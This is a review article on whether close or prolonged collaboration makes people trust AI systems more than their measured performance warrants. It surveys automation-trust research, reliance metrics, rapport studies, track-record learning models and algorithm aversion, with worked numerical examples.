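# Whether intense collaboration with AI systems makes people trust them more than their performance warrants

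## What it means for trust in an AI system to be miscalibrated

Trust calibration is the match between how well a person expects a system to perform and how well it does perform. The idea comes from research on autopilots, plant controllers and other automation, and researchers now apply it to chatbots and to AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision). People who overestimate a system may act on its wrong answers or stop checking for them, while people who underestimate it miss out on useful help.

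Whether intense collaboration makes people's expectations of an AI system less accurate is an open question. Some people spend whole working days with one system, confide in it, or turn to it when a mistake would seriously harm them. They may grow close to it and come to think it more reliable than it is. They may also learn its faults, since they see more of its work than anyone else does. Or they may check its work less as using it becomes routine, regardless of how they feel about it. The answer matters to people who take medical or personal advice from a chatbot. It also matters to operators, the people responsible for supervising an AI system's work and able to correct or stop it, because an operator who expects too much of a system may miss the errors they are there to catch.

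### Trust, reliance and measured performance

Automation researchers described both overtrust and undertrust long before chatbots. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse." Misuse can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions, and they often traced disuse to false alarms. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) gives examples of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' benefits.

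Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not guarantee it. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on something they do not trust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best choice available.

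Heavy use of an AI system is poor evidence that people trust it highly. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, who described AI systems as prone to error but used them heavily because they were available at any hour and the students could ask questions without being judged. "I use it way more than I probably should," said one. They trusted human teaching assistants more but avoided them for fear of looking incompetent. Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, and the researchers relied on the students' own accounts of how much they relied on AI.

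Trust is a person's expectation that a system will do well at what they use it for. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire or by asking people to estimate the system's accuracy. Reliance is what someone does with the output, such as accepting it, acting on it or leaving it unchecked. To judge whether either is excessive, we need to know the system's measured performance, which is how often it is right on the task when scored against known answers. Calibration is the match between trust and measured performance, and overtrust is expecting more than measured performance supports. Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, argue that overreliance is an action, not a feeling. Their example is a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security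 hole despite having the expertise to act differently.

### A worked example

Suppose three users each face the same 100 decisions with two options each, and an AI system recommends the right option in 80 of them. User A believes the system is right in 95 and follows every recommendation. User B believes it is right in 80 and also follows every recommendation. User C believes it is right in 80 but looks at each case, and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 5 of the 80 right ones.

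| User | Believes the AI is right in | AI is right in | Trust minus performance | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Decisions that come out right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 80 | +15 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 85 |
| B, after the AI gets worse | 80 | 70 | +10 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

User A overtrusts the system by 15 points and B's trust is perfectly calibrated, but both accept all 100 answers, including the 20 wrong ones, so each makes 80 correct decisions. A's overtrust therefore causes no extra errors in this example. Only C does better than the AI alone, by keeping 75 of its right answers and overturning 10 of its wrong ones. Because there are only two options, overturning a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so C makes 85 correct decisions.

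C gains by being selective about which recommendations to reject. Someone who rejected 15 at random would, on average, throw out 12 right ones and 3 wrong ones, and finish with 71 correct answers. Rejecting advice improves a person's score only when they overturn more wrong answers than right ones.

B's behaviour may therefore be reasonable. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if a person cannot spot any pattern in the system's errors, the sensible policy is to follow it every time, provided it does better than the person on average. Suppose B alone would get 60 of 100 decisions right. Following the system every time gets 80 right, and B can improve on that only by spotting some of the 20 errors. B's behaviour is undiscriminating, but whether that is a fault depends on whether the errors are detectable and how much effort it would take to look for them.

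If the system's accuracy then falls to 70 while B still believes it is 80, B overestimates it by 10 points, and 10 more decisions go wrong. This could happen because the provider altered the model or because B moved on to harder questions. Overtrust can therefore grow even when the user's trust stays the same, and a study that tracks only the user would miss the change.

Lee and See describe trust as having high temporal specificity when it follows changes in a system's capability from moment to moment, and high functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions instead of the whole system. For example, a chatbot user's trust is functionally specific if they expect good prose and shaky arithmetic. If they instead form a single impression of "the AI", they may be well calibrated on average but still overtrust it on the task at hand. Lee and See also define resolution, which is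 how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in performance produces only a small drop in trust.

### Two measures of reliance

Counting final decisions, as the table does, hides something. When a person and an AI system give the same answer, an observer cannot tell whether the person relied on the system or would have got there alone. Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by having people answer first, then showing them the AI's answer, then letting them change their minds. They count only the cases of disagreement, and calculate two shares:

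- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switches to the correct answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person keeps the correct answer.

Users A and B would each score 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, while a perfect judge of advice would score 100% on both. Suppose another person would be right in 60 of the 100 cases alone, with errors independent of the AI's. In 32 cases only the AI is right, and in 12 only the person is. If the person switches to the AI's answer in 24 of the 32 and keeps their own in 9 of the 12, they score 75% on both measures. Adding the 48 cases in which both were right gives 81 correct decisions, one more than always following the AI would give. Being fairly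 good at judging when to follow the AI therefore adds little when the AI is much more accurate than the person.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and half also saw which words had influenced it. These explanations raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, while relative self-reliance barely changed (71.9% without explanations and 69.5% with them). Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them, so the trust scores did not reflect the change in how people used good advice.

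The experiment also shows why anyone claiming overtrust has to specify which cases they used to measure the AI's performance. The model was right on 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews each participant saw so that it was right on only half of them. A participant who estimated its accuracy at 86% would have been correct about the model in general but 36 points too high for the session.

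A single summary score can also improve without people getting better at telling good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of such cases) than without them (40.0%). Reporting the two shares separately makes this visible, but many studies don't do so. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, selected because each measured appropriate reliance in some objective form. Ten reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance.

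Both shares apply only when there is a definite answer that a person can accept or reject, and conversation with a chatbot often has none. As Ibrahim and colleagues note, a user may adopt a chatbot's framing of a problem while doubting its facts, or pick up an idea over a dozen exchanges without ever accepting a particular answer. For questions without a known right answer, they propose defining overreliance by its outcome, as relying on the system and failing to get the desired result.

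*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes a case that challenges that proposal. A hiker asks an AI tool for a route as a storm approaches. The tool recommends the shorter path, which has no shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and suffers a head injury. Judged by outcome, the hiker relied too much on the tool, although its advice was correct. Benk and Sokol conclude more broadly that calibration makes sense only where someone knows the right answers and both the goals and the benchmark are fixed. A system that changes what its user wants also changes the standard by which anyone would judge its advice. This problem is most serious for emotional and personal advice, where long conversation may reshape the user's goals. Factual claims within such conversations can still be scored in the ordinary way. For example, a chatbot that misstates a drug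 dose is wrong however the user feels about the exchange.

### Why a trust questionnaire cannot show miscalibration

Most research on feelings towards AI systems relies on questionnaires, with items such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy." An answer of six out of seven is too high for a system that is right half the time and may be too low for one that almost never errs, so the score alone cannot show whether trust is miscalibrated. A rise in trust over months of use does not show that the user now trusts the system too much, since the system may have improved or the user may have begun by underrating it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of AI, likewise concludes that a high or low trust score cannot establish good judgment.

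Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated does not help either. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, each about a system of their own choosing, and asked whether their trust matched its performance. Those who trusted their system more also tended to think their trust matched its performance better. But a user who badly overtrusted a system would also report high trust and a good match. Rehman acknowledges this, noting that testing real calibration requires independent evidence of how the system performs.

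*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 418 people in the UK each saw 15 AI assessments of skin lesions, drawn from one of five sets with different mixes of right and wrong predictions. Participants rated their trust case by case and also completed a 30-item questionnaire on general trust. Which set a person had seen accounted for 6.4% of the variation in case-by-case trust but only 0.2% of the variation in questionnaire scores, so the questionnaire barely reflected the quality of the assessments. But the case-by-case ratings may not have measured trust separately from related judgments. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, and the three ratings correlated at .87 or higher, so people may have been giving one overall impression three times.

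Questionnaires are also an uncertain guide to what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a scale of trust and intention to rely correlated at .425 with how often people followed the AI's advice, so the scores accounted for only about 18% (.425 squared) of the variation in behaviour.

Pyae (2026) argues in *Verification Without Distrust* that trust and checking may be almost unrelated in everyday chatbot use. Pyae suggests that regular users check answers much as careful people proofread, as a routine they keep up whether or not they expect to find errors. The older view is that people check because they doubt, so more trust should mean less checking. In a survey of 153 mostly frequent users, 67% said they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it, and the correlation between checking and trust was .01. One respondent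 reported usually trusting the answers and always checking them.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The survey used one question for trust and one for checking, which makes a true relationship harder to detect. About 70% of respondents were students, most of them in computing or engineering. When Pyae dropped five people who had given the same answer to every item, the correlation moved to −.12, in the direction the older view predicts, though still too weak to distinguish from zero. People who say they check may also check little or badly, and nobody counted the errors they caught. Even so, if trust and checking are partly separate, one person could overtrust a system and still catch its mistakes out of habit, while another could judge the system accurately and still miss them.

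### Four ingredients of intense collaboration

"Intense collaboration" bundles together conditions that need not occur together and that might push trust in opposite directions.

Closeness is the personal side and includes rapport, a sense of mutual attention, liking and ease between a person and a conversation partner. It may grow out of warmth, which is a friendly and caring manner in a system's replies, whether or not they are accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues raise the possibility that emotional attachment to a chatbot increases reliance on it for practical as well as emotional tasks, but leave this to future research.

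Length is the amount of contact, in hours or months. A software engineer may work with a coding agent for half a year and feel no attachment to it, while a user of a companion app may feel close to it within a week. Longer contact also gives a person more chances to notice errors, if those errors become apparent.

Stakes are what the person could lose if the answer is wrong. They can be high even in a short, impersonal exchange, such as when a doctor consults a diagnostic tool once about one patient.

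Emotion or pressure refers to the person's state at the time, such as fear, grief, excitement, or the strain of a deadline or a supervisor looking on. It often accompanies high stakes, but either can occur without the other; an expert can be calm while making a grave decision. Someone who sends an AI system a frightened first message about chest pain has both, but has no closeness to the system or history with it.

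Experiments tend to vary one of these four ingredients and leave out the rest. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), for instance, varies pressure and measures its effects using relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Length is the hardest to reproduce in a laboratory. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers mostly measure reliance in one-off interactions, and that 20 of the 22 studies they examined used participants without expertise in the task. Heavy users outside the laboratory may combine all four ingredients, but an observer cannot easily tell which of them changed a person's trust, or whether the person already trusted the AI and so spent more time with it.

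## The view that closeness raises trust beyond performance

Of the three views, the first blames closeness. Someone who talks to an AI system every day comes to like it and feel understood by it, and then believes its answers more readily than its results justify. The argument has five steps:

1. People respond socially to a machine that converses with them, even when they know it is a machine.
2. Small talk, personal disclosure and a shared history build rapport.
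3. Rapport produces trust based on feeling, a sense that the partner cares and means well.
4. That feeling spreads to judgments of accuracy, so the person expects the system to be right more often than it is.
5. When the system makes mistakes, the person excuses them, and trust falls more slowly than performance.

If this view is right, the users closest to a system should have the worst-calibrated trust in it, even though they have seen more of its mistakes than anyone else. There is good evidence that people respond socially to machines and build rapport with them, but much weaker evidence that liking a system changes people's beliefs about its accuracy. The argument depends on this second claim, because a person can feel close to a chatbot and still know that it gets a fifth of its answers wrong.

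### From conversation to rapport

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum was alarmed that ordinary people so quickly believed a simple program understood them. The episode is evidence that people will confide in a machine, but it isn't evidence about overtrust, because ELIZA gave no answers that could be right or wrong.

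In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass ran experiments on how people react to computers. They proposed that people apply the same social rules to computers as to each other, an idea known as "computers are social actors." *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (Bickmore and Picard, 2005) reports that people liked computers that flattered them and preferred computers with a personality like their own. They also thought better of a computer, and cooperated with it more, when the experimenters simply presented person and machine as a team. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* adds that people apply gender stereotypes to computers with male or female voices.

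People do not treat computers exactly like other people, though. In one experiment that Bickmore and Picard discuss, participants solved a survival problem over text chat and used over four times as much relational language when they believed their partner was human. Bickmore and Picard reply that the program made few or no social overtures, so people had little to respond to. In another study, people did respond to such overtures. When a computer gradually disclosed more about itself, users shared more intimate information and became more likely to buy a product from it.

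Bickmore and Picard then tested whether rapport would last. They recruited 101 people who wanted to exercise more and divided them into three groups for a month. Two groups talked for about ten minutes a day with Laura, an animated exercise adviser with scripted lines. For one group, Laura also made small talk, joked, expressed sympathy and referred back to earlier conversations. The other group got a version of Laura without these social behaviors, and the third had no adviser.

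By day 27, users of the friendlier Laura scored 4.64 out of 7 on a measure of their bond with her, compared with 4.33 for users of the plainer version. They also liked her more (5.21 against 4.61). At the last session, 69% of them chose the farewell "Take care Laura, I'll miss you" over a plain "Bye," compared with 35% of the other group. Three users pleaded with the researchers to leave the system running. Many users found the conversations repetitive, and some found this annoying, but the difference in rapport lasted the month.

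### From rapport to trust

*First impressions of a financial AI assistant* (Schreibelmayr, Moradbakhti and Mara, 2023) describes two kinds of trust that psychologists distinguish between people. Evidence-based trust comes from judging someone's competence and reliability, while feeling-based trust comes from an emotional bond and a sense of mutual care. In 1995, the management researcher Daniel McAllister applied this distinction to working relationships between managers and argued that feeling-based trust tends to grow out of evidence-based trust, as people come to care about colleagues who have proved dependable. Once the feeling is strong, however, it may persist without evidence-based trust and start to influence how dependable the colleague seems.

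A correlation between closeness and trust is hard to interpret because good work by a system could produce both. Schreibelmayr and colleagues showed 127 people a two-minute video of a fictitious banking assistant. Those who trusted it more also thought it was more competent and more humanlike. None of them had seen it do any banking, so these judgments were correlated without any record of performance. The study cannot show which judgment came first.

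Believing that a chatbot cares is also a different mistake from believing that its tax advice is sound, and Bickmore and Picard's results suggest that one need not lead to the other. Their bond scale combined liking and trust, with items such as "My relationship with Laura is very important to me." A separate scale asked about the exercise tasks, including whether what Laura asked people to do made sense, which is closer to a judgment of competence. After a month in which the friendlier Laura successfully built rapport, the two groups barely differed on this second scale (5.21 and 5.11). Users of the friendlier Laura did not exercise more either. The researchers did not score Laura's advice for accuracy, and with about 30 people in each group they could have missed a small effect.

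Moods can also affect trust. In five experiments published in 2005, Jennifer Dunn and Maurice Schweitzer found that happy or grateful people trusted others more, and angry people trusted them less, even when the emotion had nothing to do with the person they were judging. An engineer elated at finishing a difficult project might likewise think better of the AI system that helped. But in the experiments, the effect disappeared when people recognised where their mood came from or already knew the other person well. If the finding applies to AI, moods should affect trust least in the longest collaborations, because people who have worked with a system for months know it well.

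### Does liking a system make it seem more accurate?

*Brains or Beauty* (Yuksel, Collisson and Czerwinski, 2017) tested this directly by giving some animated agents attractive faces and voices, to make them more appealing, and others neutral ones. Nineteen participants answered four sets of 15 general-knowledge questions, with 40 seconds per question and the option of searching the web. In each set, an agent offered suggestions on six questions. Reliable agents were right on five of the six and unreliable ones on three. Participants found out immediately whether each answer they gave was correct.

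Participants rated the attractive agents as more trustworthy and more accurate. They even thought the attractive agent that was right half the time was more accurate than the neutral agent that was right 83% of the time. The agents' actual reliability had no significant effect on either rating. The closeness view predicts this result, which occurred while participants were getting regular feedback.

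Attractiveness did not, however, affect how many wrong suggestions participants accepted. It did seem to affect their use of good advice. They accepted no more correct suggestions from the reliable but neutral agent than from the unreliable agents, although it offered more of them. So the attractive agents produced overtrust without extra overreliance, and participants left some of the neutral agent's good advice unused. The sample was very small, and the reliable and unreliable agents differed by only two suggestions per set. The attractive voices also sounded more human, so looks may not have been the only cause. The study also tested only a few minutes' attraction to a face, which is very different from rapport.

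In other experiments, too, what people said about a system differed from what they did with its output. In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), people gave a human partner higher trust ratings than an AI or a robot, but the type of partner had no statistically significant effect on reliance. The two effects were similar in size (.16 and .12), so a larger experiment might have found both. *Mobile Health Interventions* describes a study by Lee and Nass in which students were given opinions from fictional participants. The students rated an animated character as the most trustworthy and competent, yet conformed most to opinions shown in a plain text box.

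Disliking a machine may not protect people from its errors. In *Do not fear your robot overlords*, people watched a video of a crime and then received a misleading witness statement, supposedly prepared by a robot. The robot's appearance did not affect how much the statement misled them, even though robots that look almost human tend to make people uneasy. Yuksel and colleagues also cite a study in which flattery improved people's impressions of a computer but made them more suspicious of its feedback and less willing to accept its suggestions.

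Reviews of humanlike design also disagree. *Talking body* cites a meta-analysis of 78 studies and about 6,000 participants, which found that humanlike design had a medium-sized positive effect on trust in robots. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* found mixed results, with several experiments showing no effect or an effect only under certain conditions. Some experiments may have found no effect because their manipulations were too weak. Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley, in *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, could not make their agent seem more human, so their failure to raise trust is weak evidence about agents that do seem human.

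*Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* predicts that a humanlike avatar will raise stated trust without changing how accurately people use the system, because appearance carries no information about reliability. This is plausible for tasks where people can see the results. It is less reassuring for chatbot users who never learn whether an answer was right, because they have little to go on except their impression of the system.

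Liking a system can therefore raise people's estimates of its accuracy, but these experiments provide little evidence that it makes people accept more wrong answers. Most of the experiments varied an agent's looks or humanlike features, which are a poor substitute for rapport. Recent experiments with warmer and colder chatbots come closer to the kind of relationship this view is about.

### Do people forgive a humanlike system's errors?

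The best-known evidence for forgiveness comes from *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016). In three experiments, participants took advice that gradually became less reliable from a computer, an avatar or a human. Trust held up better when the adviser was more humanlike, which de Visser and colleagues call "trust resilience." The difference between advisers was larger under greater uncertainty, and it largely disappeared when the researchers added humanlike attempts to repair trust. This suggests that people may be similarly lenient towards a plain system if it tries to repair trust as a human would, which matters for chatbots that routinely apologise when a user points out a mistake.

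Trust can be resilient without being excessive. Suppose, hypothetically, that a system's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Users of the plain version lower their estimate of its accuracy from 95% to 60%, while users of the humanlike version lower theirs from 95% to 80%. The first group now overestimates the system by 10 points and the second by 30. If the fault is temporary and accuracy recovers to 90% before either group revises its estimate, the first underestimates the system by 30 points and the second by only 10. Trust that changes slowly is harmful when a system steadily gets worse, as in *Almost Human*, but helpful when a good system fails temporarily.

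A later replication, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, did not find the effect. In it, 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The agents' reliability fell from 100% to 67.5%, then 50%, then zero. Trust declined differently for different agents, but there was little evidence of resilience in any of them. Each participant saw every agent at every level of reliability, or about six words per combination if the words were evenly divided, which left little time to form an impression of an agent or a relationship with it. The task was also a vocabulary exercise, so the result weakens the case for a general effect but doesn't rule it out in other settings.

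In a 2026 experiment with a humanoid robot called Pepper, people responded to errors more with wariness than forgiveness. According to IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says*, errors reduced trust and the robot's influence whether or not it was expressive. When an expressive robot broke the norms of interaction, participants' levels of oxytocin, a hormone associated with social bonding, rose. Those with higher levels trusted the robot less and took its advice less often. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* adds that the loss of trust affected people's behavior only when the robot was expressive. Ayaz and de Visser (2026) acknowledge that the participants were all young men and that the team used only one robot design.

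De Visser also led *Almost Human*, so the same researcher has found trust to be both resilient and fragile. The kind of error may explain the difference. Advice that slowly gets worse is easy to excuse, whereas awkward behaviour from an expressive partner is conspicuous and may undermine the impression that made it appealing. No experiment described here compares the two kinds of error, so it is unsafe to assume that a user who feels close to an AI system will overlook its mistakes.

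Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, apply the idea of resilience to chatbots and suggest that this resilience may exceed what is warranted. They tried to make a language model seem less like a person by showing users ten answers to the same question instead of one. With 19 participants, they found no significant effects on trust or on how humanlike the model seemed. One participant took the differing answers as a sign that the model was knowledgeable.

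### What hard work together might add

Most of these studies used short, comfortable sessions. People who hold the closeness view can argue that real collaboration should have stronger effects, because difficulty brings partners together. In experiments published in 2014, Brock Bastian and colleagues had small groups of strangers do painful things together, such as holding their hands in ice water or eating hot chillies. Depending on the experiment, these groups felt closer to each other or cooperated more in a game played for money than groups who did painless versions of the tasks.

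Nobody in those experiments had a machine as a partner, so applying the result to AI is an inference. Shared suffering may be what creates the bond, and an AI system that helps a programmer through a night of failed deployments does not share the programmer's exhaustion or risk. But Reeves and Nass found that merely being on a team with a computer improved people's opinion of it, and soldiers in bomb-disposal teams have grown fond of their robots, which cannot suffer either. Bickmore and Picard also note that people maintain relationships partly by doing everyday tasks together, so routine work with a computer could create a bond even if nobody designed the computer to do so.

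Even if hardship bonds people to an AI system, they can cooperate with it without believing it is right. Soldiers can be devoted to a comrade they know is a poor navigator.

High stakes may also weaken the influence of liking. Bickmore and Picard describe the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion in which a likeable source sways people when a decision matters little to them but has little or no influence when it matters a lot. If this holds for AI, closeness should distort trust most in casual use and least when the stakes are high. That would be a serious problem for the closeness view as an account of intense work, which often combines a close relationship with important decisions.

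### Bonds without attachment

Another objection is that people do not become as close to AI systems as the view supposes. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots by a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. The reviewers used a strict definition from attachment theory, under which an attached person wants to stay near someone, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from them. They concluded that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies do not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

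The review is a useful but limited correction to imprecise claims about "attachment." The 12 studies were not exhaustive, two had not been peer reviewed, and the records of the original search had been lost. The team grouped very different technologies only to compare them, and where it could, it separated physical robots from software, and scripted chatbots from newer systems.

People who hold the closeness view can accept the conclusion, because someone can trust a system too much without being attached to it. The participants in *Brains or Beauty* overrated agents they had known for only minutes and were surely not attached to. A user could also believe a pleasant chatbot is more accurate than it is, yet not miss it when it is switched off.

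But if this reply is right and a pleasant face is enough to distort someone's estimate of accuracy, the distortion could be complete on the first day, and months of close collaboration might add nothing to it. To show that intense collaboration is the problem, researchers would have to find that overtrust grows with the bond, on tasks where they know how often the system is right. Bickmore and Picard followed the bond for a month but didn't measure accuracy. Yuksel and colleagues did measure it, but in a single session, which left no time for a bond to form.

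## The view that trust follows the system's track record

On the track-record view, the results people see over months of collaboration shape their trust in a system more than any bond with it does. They may expect too much or too little of the system at first, but each success or failure they see moves their expectation closer to its measured performance. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* notes that in early theories of trust in automation, trust depended mainly on how competently a machine did its job. If the track-record view is right, a system's heaviest users should have the best-calibrated trust in it. The closeness view instead predicts that trust will be worst calibrated among the users who feel closest to the system.

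### Operators in a simulated plant

Some of the earliest evidence comes from experiments published in 1992 and 1994, in which John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, by hand or through automatic controllers, and studied how they responded to faults. According to Lee and See, trust declined gradually after a fault and took time to recover. If the fault was permanent, trust kept falling until the operators understood it and learned to work around it. The largest change came straight after a fault, and later changes shrank exponentially. An equation of this form accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how operators relied on the automation.

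A fault in one controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. A small fault with erratic effects damaged trust more than a large but constant error, which operators can learn to correct for. The operators seem to have been learning how particular parts of the plant behaved.

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, reported two more experiments of this kind. Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced it, even a fault that had no effect on the system's overall performance. With a few exceptions, however, trust changed very little with experience. This fits the track-record view poorly, although operators have no reason to change their trust if a machine performs steadily and they judge it correctly early on.

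Muir and Moray also concluded that trust in a machine rests first on faith and only later on the machine's dependability and predictability. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability, not faith, best predicted overall trust. If anything, this failure to replicate supports the track-record view, because people can judge dependability from a machine's results.

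These experiments concern length of use, and the experimenters controlled how well the machine performed. But the participants had no personal bond with the pasteurisation plant, so the results can't show what happens when a user has both a long record to learn from and a bond with the system.

### Performance against appearance

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) combined earlier results on what makes people trust robots. Trust correlated at .34 with the robot's performance, which included reliability and false alarms, but at only .03 with its other attributes, such as personality and humanlike appearance. Performance therefore accounted for about 12% of the variation in trust (.34 squared), and the other attributes for almost none.

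Experiments showed a smaller gap between the effects of performance and attributes. Changing a robot's performance shifted trust by 0.71 standard deviations on average, and changing its attributes shifted it by 0.47. The ranking is uncertain because the performance figure comes from only two studies and the attribute figure from eight, and the effect of attributes is too large to ignore. Researchers also measured trust almost entirely by asking people once, after a specific interaction, so the meta-analysis is better evidence about early trust than about trust after months of work. It also shows only that people trust robots more when they perform better, which could be true even if people overestimate all of them.

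Hancock and colleagues describe two military robots whose reputations followed their performance. One bomb-disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon and gave it promotions and Purple Hearts for its excellent work. Soldiers in Iraq did not trust an armed robot called SWORD to be safe, because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly, and they never used it in the field. The soldiers' affection for Sgt. Talon may have resulted from its good record, which would make the case a poor example of affection distorting judgment.

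### Learned trust

In 2015, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir divided trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, including workload, risk and the person's mood. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about a particular system, first from its reputation and later from using it. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hoff and Bashir identified a system's failure rate and the transparency of its feedback as core influences on trust.

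This division lets people who hold the track-record view accept that a frightened or exhausted user may trust a system more than usual for one night, while still claiming that learned trust becomes more accurate as evidence accumulates.

A simple rule illustrates how this could work. It is a simplification, and the 0.2 is an arbitrary choice:

new trust = old trust + 0.2 × (observed success rate − old trust)

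Each step represents a batch of tasks, after which the user closes a fifth of the gap between their trust and the success rate they have observed. Suppose the system is right 60% of the time and the user starts by believing it is right 90% of the time. After one step, trust falls to 0.9 + 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.9) = 0.84. After five steps it is about 0.70, and after ten it is about 3 percentage points above the system's actual success rate.

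Now suppose the user notices only a quarter of the errors and counts every other answer as a success. The system still gets 40% of its answers wrong, but the user sees only 10% go wrong. The observed success rate of 0.9 equals the user's starting trust, so their trust never changes. The user will overestimate the system's accuracy by 30 percentage points for as long as they work with it.

| Starting trust | Share of errors noticed | Observed success rate | Trust after 1 step | Trust after 5 steps | Trust in the long run |
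|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | All | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | Half | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | A quarter | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | A quarter | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.9 |

The user in the bottom row starts with perfectly calibrated trust, but experience leads them to overestimate the system by 20 points after five steps, even though they feel no attachment to it. A more careful user could avoid this by not counting unchecked answers as confirmed successes.

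The track-record view therefore depends on people seeing the system's errors, and how many they see varies with the task. A programmer finds out within minutes that an AI agent's code crashes, but may not discover a security hole for months. Someone who asks a chatbot how to handle a family quarrel may never learn whether the advice was good.

Trust also affects how much evidence people get. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more. Lee and See point out that trust may then keep growing despite occasional faults. People who distrust a system may stop using it and so not find out when it improves. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust in the pasteurisation plant did not fully recover when the automation became more reliable.

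People who hold this view conclude that intense work with an AI system improves calibration, because more hours give the user more evidence. An engineer who has used a coding agent every day for six months should know which jobs it does badly. *Brains or Beauty* challenges this view, because its participants overrated the attractive agents despite immediate feedback. But those participants had only a very short record to learn from, and recent experiments on feedback are a better test.

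### Algorithm aversion

Seeing a system make errors can also put people off it, even when it is better than the alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) demonstrated this in five studies. In one, 361 people forecast business students' percentile ranks among their classmates. Some participants first saw the results of 15 forecasts by a statistical model. Others saw the results of their own forecasts, of both or of neither. Everyone then chose whether to bet on the model or on themselves for ten more forecasts, earning $1 for each one within 5 percentiles of the truth. The model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts.

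In all four studies that varied what participants saw, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. In two of these studies, on airline passenger numbers, people made nearly twice as much error as the model. Even participants who had seen the model outperform the human forecaster were less likely to choose it, though in one of the four studies this difference could have been due to chance. Seeing the human forecaster's larger mistakes did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human.

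Estimates from the business-student study suggest that people can overestimate a model's accuracy and still use it too little. This complicates the view, held by many researchers, that algorithm aversion shows people trust good systems too little. Participants who had seen no results guessed that 47% of the model's forecasts would be within 5 percentiles, while those who had seen only the model's results guessed 28%. Judging from the payouts, the true figure was about 18%. Seeing the model's errors therefore made people's trust more accurate, though still too high, but they also used the model less when they should have used it more.

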